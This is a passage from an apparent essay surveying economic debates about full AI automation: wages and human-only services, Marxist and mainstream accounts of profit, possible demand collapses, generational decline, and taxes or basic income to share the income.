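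Smith presents his optimistic outcome as possible but not certain. It requires a limit on AI that does not also limit people. A shortage of chips would meet this condition, because people do not need chips to think. But if energy were scarce, AI companies could outbid people for the energy they need to live. Smith therefore favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

Horses are the standard example of what could go wrong. They still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers collapsed. Smith argues that this was mainly because stables took up urban land and horses took up people's time, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer of them. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants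 one, or pay above any particular level.

Unlike a horse, a farm labourer could learn to drive a tractor and so become more productive, but that advantage disappears once tractors drive themselves. In Patel's interview, the economist Alex Imas drew a distinction that could survive full automation. Customers may care whether a person serves them, whereas nobody cared whether a horse or an engine pulled the cart. People also own property and have political power, and Smith expects most governments to step in before AI prices people out of food and energy. Those protections could keep people alive and comfortable without making their work worth more.

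Employing people could also have costs that Smith's example leaves out. Patel suggested, and Trammell agreed, that it would be hard to fit people into production designed for AI systems that work thousands of times faster. If one slow or unreliable step spoils the finished product, a firm may not hire people even if they would work for almost nothing.

### Services that only people can provide

Hanson also considers a case in which customers insist on being served by a person, perhaps for the status it brings. If they spend a constant fraction of output on such services, wages rise with output per person, even when machines can do everything else. Keeping his earlier figures, he lets labour's exponent fall from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

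If that change happened all at once, wages would fall by 80 per cent. But with growth this fast, they would return to their old level in about five and a half years and then keep rising. Even 5 per cent of a rapidly growing economy can support high wages, provided the share stays at 5 per cent.

Imas's *What will be scarce?* gives reasons to think that such spending will hold up. When machines made food cheaper, Americans spent some of the savings on other things. The share of the workforce in farming fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent, and workers moved to manufacturing and then to services. Imas cites an estimate that more than three-quarters of such shifts happen because people want different things as they get richer, rather than because relative prices change. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth,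 but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, where contact with people is often part of the appeal.

Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy rather than one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21 per cent more. This suggests that AI involvement makes a work feel less exclusive. The experiment does not show how much more patients would pay for a human nurse, or whether people who grow up with AI will feel the same way.

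Trammell challenged the argument in a comment on Imas's essay. He wrote that the rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then. Yet people still spend almost nothing on human performers, probably because inventors have given them so many other things to buy. In Patel's interview, he imagined a Mongolian economist of the distant past who expects people to get their fill of yoghurt, yurts and horses and then spend all their money on singers. That economist would not have foreseen the goods that machines later made possible.

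Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor might leave the paperwork and much of the medicine to machines but still explain the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and customers might pay extra for that. He counts education, care, hospitality and some local services among the jobs where a human presence matters, and says they employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But customers might be happy to leave many of these workers' tasks to a machine, so the figure does not measure what the human part is worth. In the interview with Patel, Imas said economists do not yet have the data to tell which jobs would keep their value.

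Human-only services could also shrink as a share of the economy even if tastes don't change. Patel pointed out that only people care whether a barista is human. If a growing share of output goes into machines that build other machines, a smaller share reaches baristas. Hanson's version avoids this problem by assuming that people consume a constant fraction of output. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than others and could end up with most of the wealth. The economy would then increasingly produce what they want.

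Pay can rise even as labour's share of income shrinks. If output per person grows by 30 per cent a year and the share spent on human-only services shrinks by 10 per cent a year, spending per person on those services still rises by 17 per cent a year. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, and claims only that it will remain substantial. This argument depends on customers refusing machine substitutes, however good they become. Restrepo doubts they would, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

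## Whether robots can create value, and what that means for profit

In Restrepo's model, the owners of compute end up with almost all income. But Song expects owners to do badly too, because an economy with hardly any human workers would have hardly any profit. Song's conclusion rests on Karl Marx's theory of value in *Capital*, in which profit comes only from human work. Marxists disagree about whether the theory still holds when machines can do everything, and mainstream economists explain profit without it.

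### Where Marx thought profit comes from

Marx wanted to explain how owners can make a profit even when everything, including workers' time, sells at its full value. *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Ian Wright, 2021) illustrates Marx's answer with a restaurant, which is replaced here with a bakery. In Marx's theory, the value of a loaf is the labour it takes to produce, including the labour that went into the flour and the oven. An oven that bakes 500,000 loaves before it wears out passes on a 500,000th of its value to each one. Marx called machinery and materials constant capital because they pass on their existing value to the product without adding any more.

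He called spending on wages variable capital, because workers can add more value than they cost. An employer pays for labour power, which is a person's ability to work. The value of labour power is the labour needed to produce what the wage buys. Suppose a baker's food, housing and other needs take four hours of work to produce, and the baker works for eight. Four of those hours cover the wage, and the other four produce surplus value, which the owner keeps. The owner can increase surplus value by making the baker work longer or harder. It also grows when technology makes food and housing cheaper, because fewer hours then cover the wage.

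The rate of profit compares this surplus with what the owner spent:

rate of profit = surplus value / (constant capital + variable capital)

If owners spend 80 on machinery and materials and 20 on wages, and the workers produce a surplus of 20, the rate of profit is 20 per cent. If machines then replace most of the workers throughout the economy, owners might spend 95 on machinery and materials and 5 on wages. If each hour of work still yields the same surplus, the total surplus falls to 5 and the rate of profit to 5 per cent. With 99 spent on machinery and materials and 1 on wages, the rate is 1 per cent.

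Pay cuts could not sustain profit for long. In the last case, the workers add 2 in value and receive 1 in wages. Even if they worked for nothing, owners would make only 2 on an outlay of 99.

Owners automate anyway because the first firm to install a machine can charge a price that reflects its rivals' higher costs. Its advantage disappears when the rivals install the machine too and the price drops. Each owner gains by moving early, but together they remove the labour that, on this theory, produces all their profits.

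### The end of profit, and a way out

In Song's model, each hour of work produces the same surplus value however far AI has spread, so if AI replaces 80 per cent of labour, total surplus value also falls by 80 per cent. Song assumes Marx's theory, so the model cannot be evidence for it.

*What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 essay in Jacobin, concludes that the falling rate of profit "spells the doom of capitalism" because capitalists will not invest if they expect no return. The inequality economist Branko Milanović opens his blog post *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* with the same argument. He traces it to early twentieth-century Marxists such as Rosa Luxemburg and Henryk Grossman, but he thinks there is a way out.

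Milanović expects automation to increase demand for work in which people are better than AI or customers prefer a person, such as nursing, sport and the best teaching. In Marx's theory, the industries that employ people for this work can supply profit to the automated ones, because capital moves between industries until all of them earn the same rate of profit. Suppose the automated industries spend 900 on machinery and nothing on wages, while the human services spend 20 on equipment and 80 on wages and produce a surplus of 80. The whole economy then makes a profit of 80 on an outlay of 1,000, or 8 per cent. For both to earn that rate, the automated industries must sell goods with a value of 900 for 972, and the human services must sell output with a value of 180 for 108.

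Tessa Morris-Suzuki discussed an earlier version of this idea in *Robots and Capitalism* (1984). The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel had argued that automated firms could profit only by absorbing surplus value from the rest of the economy. Morris-Suzuki thought that writing software might keep supplying surplus value after robots had taken over manufacturing, but she expected machines to take over that work too.

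Milanović's solution has a similar weakness. If the automated industries grew tenfold and the human services did not grow, the rate of profit would fall below 1 per cent. He therefore needs demand for human services to keep up with automation, and Imas needs the same for wages to hold up.

Larry Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, doubts that capitalism would ever get close to full automation. People who lose their jobs compete for the remaining ones and accept low pay, so firms have less reason to buy expensive robots. But this slows automation only while robots cost more than low-paid workers, and on Barnett's argument robots could eventually cost less than a person needs to live on.

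### The robot in the taxi

Wright defends Marx against an obvious objection, which he presents as a kind of Turing test. A taxi company hides its driver from passengers in a box, then replaces the driver with a robot that costs exactly as much to build and maintain as the driver earned. Passengers notice no difference, and the company makes the same profit. If the driver was producing surplus value, the robot seems to be producing it too.

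Wright rejects several of the usual Marxist replies. One is that value is a social relation between people, but he thinks this merely restates the theory. Another is that workers can stop profits altogether by going on strike, but a machine can also stop profits by breaking down. A third is that people build the machines, but people have always used tools and animals to help build them.

Wright himself argues that Marx's theory explains changes in profit rather than its level. Suppose people start ordering more restaurant meals for home delivery. Human taxi drivers notice and begin to deliver food between passengers, which raises their company's profit. Robots that can only drive passengers carry on as before. In Wright's view, people can find ways to work harder or better in any job, whereas a machine has only particular abilities.

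That makes value depend on abilities, and engineers can give machines new abilities. Wright accepts this and imagines future robot taxis that spot new markets on their own. He calls such machines "hybrid capital" and says they would create surplus value until they became obsolete. He expects the sharp distinction between human and machine labour to disappear in the very long run. His defence therefore applies to the machines of 2021, but it does not show that full automation would end profit, because machines that could do every kind of work could also look for better ways to do it.

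Peter Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Wright has confused profit with productivity. He gives the example of Einstein, who developed special relativity in his spare time while working at a patent office. The theory transformed industry, but in Marx's account only his paid work contributed to profits. Ross also asks whether Wright would count ChatGPT as a source of value, since AI models already show some creativity.

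Ross argues that machines cannot be a source of profit because they are commodities that any capitalist can buy. If a robot made goods worth more than the robot itself, investors would build more robots until the goods sold for only what the robot cost. Workers are different because they have only their labour power to sell, while capitalists control the means of production. This unequal bargain lets owners keep part of what workers produce. Ross is also answering Gil Schaeffer, who, in a letter about Wright's essay, had accused Marx of keeping "two sets of accounting books, one for machines and one for labor."

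### Labour value and oil value

Schaeffer's complaint has a mathematical counterpart. *The Struggle with Inequality* (2021) describes the well-known result that, in the standard case, profits are positive if and only if workers do surplus labour. But economists can do the same sums for petroleum or wheat. For example, they can add up all the petroleum that goes into a product, directly or indirectly, and call the total its petroleum value.

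Renaud and Cockshott (2016) show in *Humans, Robots and Values* that oil can also yield a surplus. If producing a barrel takes a third of a barrel, the other two-thirds are surplus, just as the baker's last four hours are. An economy can't keep going unless it produces more of each basic input than it uses up, so any of these inputs could play the role Marx gave to labour.

Renaud and Cockshott still prefer labour, because it predicts prices better. They report that across the industries of almost any country, the labour content of an industry's output correlates at more than 0.95 with what that output sells for, and that the correlations for oil, steel and energy are weaker. Part of labour's correlation may reflect size alone, since larger industries employ more people and sell more. But size should also raise the correlations for the other measures, so labour's lead is still some evidence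 in its favour.

They also give an explanation, taken from the mathematicians Emmanuel Farjoun and Moshé Machover. The price of a biscuit has to cover the wages of the people who baked it, milled the flour and grew the wheat. Firms that charge less tend to go bankrupt, so prices stay fairly close to labour content. In a fully automated economy there would be no wages to cover. Even if labour content is a good guide to prices today, this explanation gives no reason to expect prices to fall to zero when labour content does.

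### Profit without workers

Ian Steedman's reply, also titled *Robots and Capitalism*, works out prices and profits for an imaginary economy before and after full automation. Its three industries make software, hardware and a consumer good. Each period they use up five units of software and eight of hardware. They produce the same amounts again, plus one unit of the consumer good, which is the economy's whole income. Before machines take over their work, workers in the software industry supply one unit of labour and receive half of the consumer good.

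| | With one unit of labour | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0.5 | 0 |
| Surplus value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Profit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost of software and hardware | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Rate of profit | 13.3% | 31.7% |

All the amounts except the rate of profit are in units of the consumer good. Without labour, surplus value is zero, but the rate of profit more than doubles. Owners still receive a profit because the economy produces more than it uses up, and the extra output belongs to them. The size of the increase depends on the assumption, which favours owners, that replacing the workers takes no additional machines. If it took many more machines, the rate of profit could fall, but it would stay above zero as long as the economy still produced more than it used up.

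Steedman concluded that full automation would reveal a limit of the labour theory of value rather than of capitalism. In a reply to a reader on the World Socialist Web Site (2003), Nick Beams objected that Steedman's school had rejected Marx's analysis of value altogether, not corrected it. Ross quotes Beams's defence of that analysis, which starts from the fact that markets treat very different goods as equals. Beams thinks such goods must have in common the labour that produced them. But Steedman calculated his prices from physical inputs, ownership and competition, so his result holds whatever "value" means.

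Renaud and Cockshott, who defend the labour theory for today's economy, also think profit could survive without workers. They use a growth model by the mathematician John von Neumann, in which an economy produces goods in the same proportions as it uses them up. Suppose it starts a year with 100 robots and 100 tonnes of steel, uses them all up, and ends the year with 110 robots and 110 tonnes of steel. Whatever the price of a robot in steel, the owners have 10 per cent more than they started with, so the rate of profit equals the rate of growth. Von Neumann treated labour as one more product, made from food and clothing, so robots can replace it without changing the mathematics.

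If the owners reinvested the whole surplus, robot firms would buy from and sell to one another, without any human consumers, and expand until they reached the physical limits of the Earth. Renaud and Cockshott call this the *reductio ad absurdum* of capitalism. Owners could instead take it all as luxuries, and the economy would stop growing but still make a profit.

Renaud and Cockshott expect low profits while every industry still needs some people. Marxist and mainstream theories both predict that returns fall as the amount of machinery per worker rises. Renaud and Cockshott point to Japan, which uses many robots and where the return on capital has fallen very low, although an ageing population and other changes may also have contributed. If they are right, profits could shrink for decades as automation advances, then recover once robots can replace the last essential workers.

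In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff challenge the belief of some other Marxists that capital will always depend on human labour. According to a review by Bozkurt (2023), they argue that AGI could acquire traits Marx considered distinctively human, such as imagination and the ability to learn. AGI would then be more than equipment and could become a new working class. Khreiche (2020), in another review, adds that the book cites research on animals and the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol as evidence that creativity is not uniquely human. People might end up as "outdated hardware" for capitalism. In a 2019 interview with DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford warned those who hope that AI will free people from capital that it could also end capital's dependence on people.

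Workers in Marx's sense sell their own labour power for a wage. An AGI owned by a company would be closer to a slave, and Ross says that slaves produce no surplus value in Marx's theory. An AGI could therefore have every human ability and still not count as a worker for Marxists who define value as Ross does.

### Robots that build robots

*Main Concepts and Principles of Political Economy* (2023) explains that in neoclassical theory, the mainstream view, the rate of profit is the marginal product of capital. Profit therefore needs no special source. A machine earns money because it adds to output and there are not enough machines to do everything people would pay for. This holds whether people or other machines built it.

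For an economy in which machines build machines, a simple formula is enough:

Y = A × K

K is now the number of machines, A is the number each machine can build in a year, and Y is the total they build. If A is 0.3, 100 machines build 30 more in a year. If 10 wear out, the owner ends the year with 120 machines, a return of 20 per cent. The return is A minus the fraction of machines that wear out, which is also the rate at which the stock of machines can grow.

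Owners would not rent out their machines for a return of less than 20 per cent a year, because they could have them build more machines instead. Doubling the number of machines does not reduce the return, because each new one builds as many as the last. If owners reinvest everything, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year. If they replace the 10 worn-out machines and consume the rest of the output, the economy does not grow, but capital still earns 20 per cent. How much people could earn working alongside such machines depends on what else is scarce.

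Ross also considers a self-reproducing robot that works ten hours a day, spending four on its own upkeep and reproduction and six on making widgets. Because the robot costs its owner nothing to produce, Ross expects competition to push the price of widgets to zero. But the owner could use those six hours to build more robots instead. If six hours a day for a year would build a fifth of an additional robot, the owner will make widgets only if a year's supply sells for at least a fifth of the price of a robot, a return of 20 per cent a year.

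The same reasoning applies to Ross's claim that competition would force the price of the goods a robot makes down to the cost of the robot. Suppose the robot costs $100,000 and makes goods worth $100,000 over ten years. Nobody would buy it if they could earn 20 per cent a year elsewhere, so fewer firms would make those goods and the price would rise. Competition removes only the profit above the normal return.

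That return could still fall. Brian Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital can keep accumulating only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward people for saving. If land or energy runs short, each machine builds fewer new ones. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year and savers want a return of 4 per cent, owners will stop adding machines once A has fallen to 0.14. Capital then earns 4 per cent, much less than 20 but more than zero.

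Albrecht adds that, as in Hanson's model, owners also lose money when their machines go out of date. If the price of robots falls by 15 per cent a year relative to other goods, an owner whose 100 robots become 120 within a year is only 2 per cent richer.

### Disputes about words and about money

This disagreement is partly about what "value" means. Slave owners often grew rich by selling what enslaved people produced. If enslaved people nevertheless produced no surplus value, as Ross says, then only wage workers can create it. By that definition, a robot creates no surplus value, however capable it is, though its owner could still grow rich. Wright ties value to an ability to change how production works, so he can say that future machines might create it. No experiment could show which of them is right about this, because they are describing different things.

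Song and Ross predict that owners would earn no return in money under full automation. Steedman, Renaud and Cockshott, and mainstream economists predict that they would, provided machines produce more than they use up and somebody owns the result. The case for a return is stronger, because owners whose machines can build more machines have no reason to give away the output.

The profits of highly automated firms today cannot show whether robots create value, because Mandel's followers can attribute those profits to surplus value from firms that still employ people. A better test would be the average return across the whole economy as human labour approaches zero. Milanović gives another reason to expect profits to disappear, which does not depend on Marx's theory. If nobody earns a wage, it is unclear who would buy what the machines make.

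## Whether the economy would lose its customers

When a bank replaces a clerk with an AI system, it saves the clerk's salary, but the shops, restaurants and garages where the clerk spent that salary lose a customer. If most employers did the same, they could end up with cheaper production but too few buyers. Whether this argument holds depends on who receives the income that workers lose and what those people do with it. Unlike Marx's account of profit, it doesn't rely on a theory of value.

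Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, put this argument to Hanson in 2009. Hanson had described an economy that doubles every 18 months while wages fall, which Ford thought was impossible. In the blog post *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, Ford argued that wages pay for most consumer spending, so spending has to fall when most people's wages do. He argued that more investment could not make up for it, because firms invest to sell to consumers later. Ford also doubted that people could live on shares instead of wages. A share is worth what investors expect the firm to earn, and a firm without customers earns little. Share prices would rise only if investors already believed that rising share prices would give people money to spend, which Ford considered circular.

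Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that any share of output that stops going to workers goes to the owners of capital instead. Ford had written in his book *The Lights in the Tunnel* that mass production needs many customers, because even a very rich person will not buy 40 phones. Hanson answered that firms could make whatever the rich wanted instead. He is right that weak demand for phones need not mean weak demand for everything, but owners can also leave money unspent, whatever firms offer them.

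### How far spending could fall

In a hypothetical economy with an income of $100, workers receive $60 and owners $40. Workers spend 90 per cent of their income on consumption and owners spend 40 per cent, so consumption is $70 and investment is the other $30. If AI shifts $15 of income from workers to owners, workers cut their spending by $13.50 and owners raise theirs by $6, so consumption falls by $7.50. Unless other spending rises by the same amount, firms cannot sell everything they make.

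When one person spends a dollar less, someone else earns a dollar less. Firms sell less and cut production, which lowers wages and profits, so people cut their spending again. If investment stays at $30, income falls until it reaches $80.

| | Before the shift | First effect | After incomes adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $45 | $36 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $55 | $44 |
| Consumption | $70 | $62.50 | $50 |
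| Investment | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Total spending | $100 | $92.50 | $80 |

The spending rates are invented. The shift in income is as large as the fall in labour's share in the extreme scenario for 2030 by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, but their scenario leaves out this feedback. The slump would not happen if investment rose from $30 to $37.50, if $15 were transferred back to workers, or if owners spent 54 per cent of their income instead of 40 per cent.

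Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, predicts that firms will produce more and more while fewer people can afford their products. But the model has no equation for spending, so it cannot show a shortage of customers. Stiefenhofer also concludes that wages fall to zero, but this does not follow from the model. It multiplies human labour and AI together, as Barnett multiplies labour and capital, and in such a formula labour earns more when it is scarcer. If labour's exponent is 0.6 and firms cut the workforce to a hundredth of its size, the remaining workers' pay rises about sixfold.

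### Why firms would not hold back

A company that employed everyone would notice that layoffs reduced its own sales, but competing firms have less reason to care. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show this with a model of identical firms in one industry. Suppose there are seven firms, and each pays $100 for a task when a person does it and $30 when AI does it. A displaced worker makes up 30 per cent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. Automating one worker's task saves $70 and reduces the industry's sales by $35. The firm that automates keeps the $70 but loses only $5 of sales, because its six rivals lose the other $30.

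Suppose the cost of setting up AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, stopping when the next would cost $65 to set up. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales from each automated task and stop at 35 per cent. Acting separately, they get only about a quarter of the profit that automation could have added.

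With more expensive AI, the firms would do worse than if they had never automated. If AI cost $80 a task, a firm would save $20 and lose $5 of its own sales by automating one, so it would automate the easiest tasks. But each automated task would still reduce the industry's sales by $35, and all seven firms would end up with lower profits. Foreseeing this would not stop them, because automating these tasks is profitable for each firm whatever the others do. A promise to hold back would be hard to enforce, since a firm cannot easily check which tasks its rivals have automated.

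This is a better argument for excessive automation than for a collapse in demand. Firms in the model always sell everything they produce, and weaker spending lowers their prices. The basic version assumes owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products and that nobody spends the $30 that firms pay for AI. If owners spent half of their profits on those products, the firms would automate 61 per cent of tasks instead of 65. In a whole economy, payments for AI would become someone's income too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas nevertheless think that a one-industry model understates the problem, because people who lose their jobs cut their spending in every industry.

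Lower prices can also lead firms to expand. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70 per cent of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. When it cost as much as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points, because AI systems took jobs that people would have filled without saving firms any money to expand. How many people lost out depended on how strongly customers responded to lower prices. Customers who have lost their own pay are unlikely to respond much.

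### Where the workers' money goes

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that a piece of fiction about such a collapse gripped Wall Street in February 2026. The piece, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is written as an investment memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen by 38 per cent. Companies in the story replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and the companies that sell to them buy more AI to protect their profits.

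One company in the scenario used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers have lost $30 million, but $15 million of that goes to AI suppliers, who pay engineers, builders and power companies or keep it as profit. The other $15 million becomes profit for the company or lower prices for its customers, so all the money the workers lost has gone to someone else.

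Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, based its rebuttal on this point. In national accounts, output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if output rises, at least one of these must rise too. That rules out what Citrini Research calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates through the economy. In the same debate, Finviz quoted the economist MacDonell, who appealed to Say's law, the principle that producing something creates the income to buy it.

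But the accounts also balance in a slump. In the example, output equals spending at $80, just as it did at $100, because firms have stopped making what they cannot sell. When Hanson denied that disruption implied falling production, Ford (2009) answered with a graph of American output during the recession at the time. The accounting shows that someone else receives the workers' lost income, but not that they will spend it.

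If owners save more than firms want to borrow, interest rates tend to fall. Cheaper loans make more factories, houses and data centres worth building, and lower returns discourage saving. A central bank can speed this up by cutting its own rate, and MacDonell thought in early 2026 that America's Federal Reserve had room to do so. Citadel Securities put investment in AI at about $650 billion, or 2 per cent of American output. Filling the gap in the example would take additional investment of almost four times that amount.

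Full automation could make investment on that scale attractive. Machines that build more machines could earn a high return, and Trammell and Korinek point out that the interest rate would have to match that return. Firms would then compete for savings. Ford's objection that investment needs future consumers would also be weaker, because robot makers could sell to one another for a long time, as in the robot economy Renaud and Cockshott describe.

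The dangerous period is more likely to come earlier, when AI has begun to cut pay but new data centres still have to wait for power, chips and permits. Spending could also depend heavily on the stock market. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, judged that high share prices were doing more than AI investment to support American spending. Bivens considered both fragile, and share prices more so.

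Citadel Securities argues that AI could cause a lasting slump only if adoption became much faster, AI replaced nearly all workers, governments did not respond, investment opportunities were few and compute was unlimited. A temporary slump would require much less. In the example, output falls by a fifth after AI has moved 15 per cent of income, if nothing offsets the lost spending.

### When the gap stays open

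Interest rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money. If owners still want to save more than firms want to invest at a rate of zero, the central bank cannot close the gap by cutting further. Economists call this a liquidity trap. Cheaper production can make the trap worse by causing prices to fall. If AI lowers prices by 3 per cent a year, someone who borrows at zero interest for a year must repay money that buys about 3 per cent more goods than it did when they borrowed it.

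Longer lives push interest rates down too, because people save more for retirement. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, better AI raises rates because firms want more capital to use it. A liquidity trap is therefore most likely if AI reduces pay without creating many good investments. Citrini Research adds that cheap credit cannot make a displaced worker's skills valuable again. It would not restore that worker's pay, but total spending could still recover if other people borrowed and built more.

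Debts can turn a fall in pay into a much larger fall in spending. Suppose a family takes home $8,000 a month and pays $2,400 of it on a mortgage. If its pay halves, the mortgage payment stays the same, and the money left for everything else drops from $5,600 to $1,600, a fall of more than 70 per cent. Cheaper goods help only a little. Ford remarked that many low-paid workers would struggle with housing and health care even if everything at Wal-Mart were free.

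Citrini Research puts the American mortgage market at about $13 trillion and notes that lenders assume borrowers will keep earning roughly what they earn now, often for 30 years. Many of the loans behind the 2008 crisis were bad from the start, but in Citrini's scenario for 2028, the borrowers have good credit and made large down payments, and their loans become risky only when AI reduces the value of their work.

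Ford described how mortgage defaults might spread. Unemployment reaches 20 per cent, house prices plunge, and homeowners expect to lose their jobs sooner or later. They stop paying and save the money, reasoning that lenders cannot evict everyone. The banks' losses could then make it harder for healthy firms to borrow. Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but denied that production had to fall. It does not have to, but it can fall when a financial system breaks down, as it did in the 2009 recession, even though the factories and the skills to run them still existed.

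Government budgets also depend on wages. Citrini Research describes American federal revenue as essentially a tax on human time, because most of it comes from taxes on income and payrolls. If the government in the earlier example takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of owners' income, its revenue falls from $24 to $21.75 when AI moves $15 from wages to owners, and to $17.40 if output then drops to $80. The government would then have lost more than a quarter of its revenue while more people needed benefits.

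A national government that borrows in its own currency can usually cover such a shortfall for a while, because owners need somewhere safe to put their surplus savings. Local governments have less freedom to borrow. In the scenario for 2028, American states that rely on income tax run into trouble, and Congress argues while the slump deepens. These failures are more political than economic, but they would have the same effect on spending.

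### A slower decline across generations

Cheap machines could also make people poorer over several generations, without a panic or unsold goods. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models people who live for two periods. The young have few skills and compete with smart machines for work, while the old have skills that the machines make more valuable. Better machines therefore help the old and lower the pay of the young, who then can't afford to save or train as much. The next generation starts out with less equipment and fewer skills, which lowers its pay further.

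An example with invented numbers shows how the loss builds up. Suppose workers each earn $200,000 while young and save half of it, which pays for the next generation's equipment. Pay rises more slowly than the amount of equipment, so four times as much equipment would double pay. Smart machines then cut pay by 20 per cent for any given amount of equipment.

| Generation | Equipment per worker | Pay while young | Savings |
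|---|---|---|---|
| Before smart machines | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| First | $100,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Second | $80,000 | $143,000 | $72,000 |
| Third | $72,000 | $135,000 | $68,000 |
| Eventually | $64,000 | $128,000 | $64,000 |

The machines directly cut pay by only 20 per cent, but pay eventually falls by 36 per cent. The decline slows and then stops, as in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model. If the machines also raise the return on savings, these workers recover part of the loss in old age.

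Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) used a model in *Robots* to work out when better robots are most likely to harm young workers and their descendants. The risk is greater if people save little, if customers readily switch to goods that robots can make, and if workers depend heavily on traditional equipment, because robots can draw investment away from it. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots make later generations poorer while large ones make them richer, possibly because a small improvement is enough to reduce pay but only a large one raises the return on savings enough to compensate.

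Software can play the same role as robots. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models an economy in which high-tech workers write code that lasts, so the code they have already written reduces demand for their future work. Their pay and savings fall, and under some conditions everyone is worse off in the long run. Careful redistribution can prevent this in the model. Similarly, in the two other models, every generation can benefit if older owners transfer part of their gains to the young, who can then keep saving.

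In the generational models, the economy declines slowly because retired owners spend too much of the income, leaving too little to pay for new equipment, whereas Ford's collapse happens because the people who receive the income spend too little of it. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than wage earners. If that continued, a shift of income to owners would make the generational decline less likely and a shortage of spending more likely.

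Wages might also rise, which would remove the first step of the decline. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* finds that AI raises wages unless it can replace labour far more easily than current estimates suggest. This offers little reassurance about full automation, in which AI could replace labour that easily.

The outcome can also depend on who gains the new skills and profits. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) compares two scenarios. In one, automation mainly hurts low-skilled workers, and consumption and the capital stock both fall below what they would have been without it. In the other, productivity gains dominate and both rise. Both also rise substantially if more workers move into high-skilled jobs, even with the same amount of automation.

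### Who owns the machines

Hanson expects people to live well even after wages collapse, if they keep their share of capital. As the economist Bryan Caplan explained in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. This applies to people as a group, but a person who owns nothing would have only their wages.

Suppose the average person in a country receives $60,000 a year in wages and $40,000 from capital. AI then doubles output, while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 10 per cent. The average person then receives $20,000 in wages and $180,000 from capital, so average income doubles even though wages fall by two-thirds. In the United States, however, the richest tenth of households owned about two-thirds of household wealth in the mid-2020s, and the poorer half owned about 2.5 per cent, according to Federal Reserve estimates.

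Someone who earns the average wage needs at least 29 per cent of the average amount of capital to come out ahead. If wealth is as unequal as in the United States, people in the poorer half own about 5 per cent of the average amount, and their income falls from $62,000 to $29,000. Restoring it would take about 8 per cent of the country's new output, which is easily affordable, but the money would have to come from people who had no commercial reason to give it up. Most of the poorer half could not catch up by buying shares later, because their wages would already have fallen.

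### Ways to share the income

Ford concluded that governments would eventually have to provide extra income to most of the population to keep consumption going. One option is a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. The main objection is its cost before the economy has grown. In the example above, paying each person $20,000 takes 20 per cent of output before AI doubles output, and 10 per cent afterwards. People who lose their jobs early in the transition need the money while it still takes the larger share.

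Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also object that a basic income gives firms no reason to automate less. In their example, each firm would still save $70 by automating a task and lose only $5 in sales. But if the aim is to keep people fed and businesses supplied with customers, the payments can work even while firms replace their staff as fast as before.

Taxes on capital could pay for such an income. OpenAI has suggested taxing capital more heavily, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI companies may have to pay more, according to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. The usual objection is that owners would invest less. If machines earn 20 per cent a year and the government takes half, owners still get 10 per cent, which may be enough to keep them investing. But they could earn the full 20 per cent by building the machines in a country without the tax, so the objection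 is strongest when a country acts alone.

A tax on AI profits might also bring in too little at first. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, the profits of a company with a monopoly on AI are initially too small to compensate the workers AI replaces, so the government would also have to tax people whose pay AI raises, such as machine-learning engineers. As AI improves, the monopoly's profits grow until they alone can cover the compensation.

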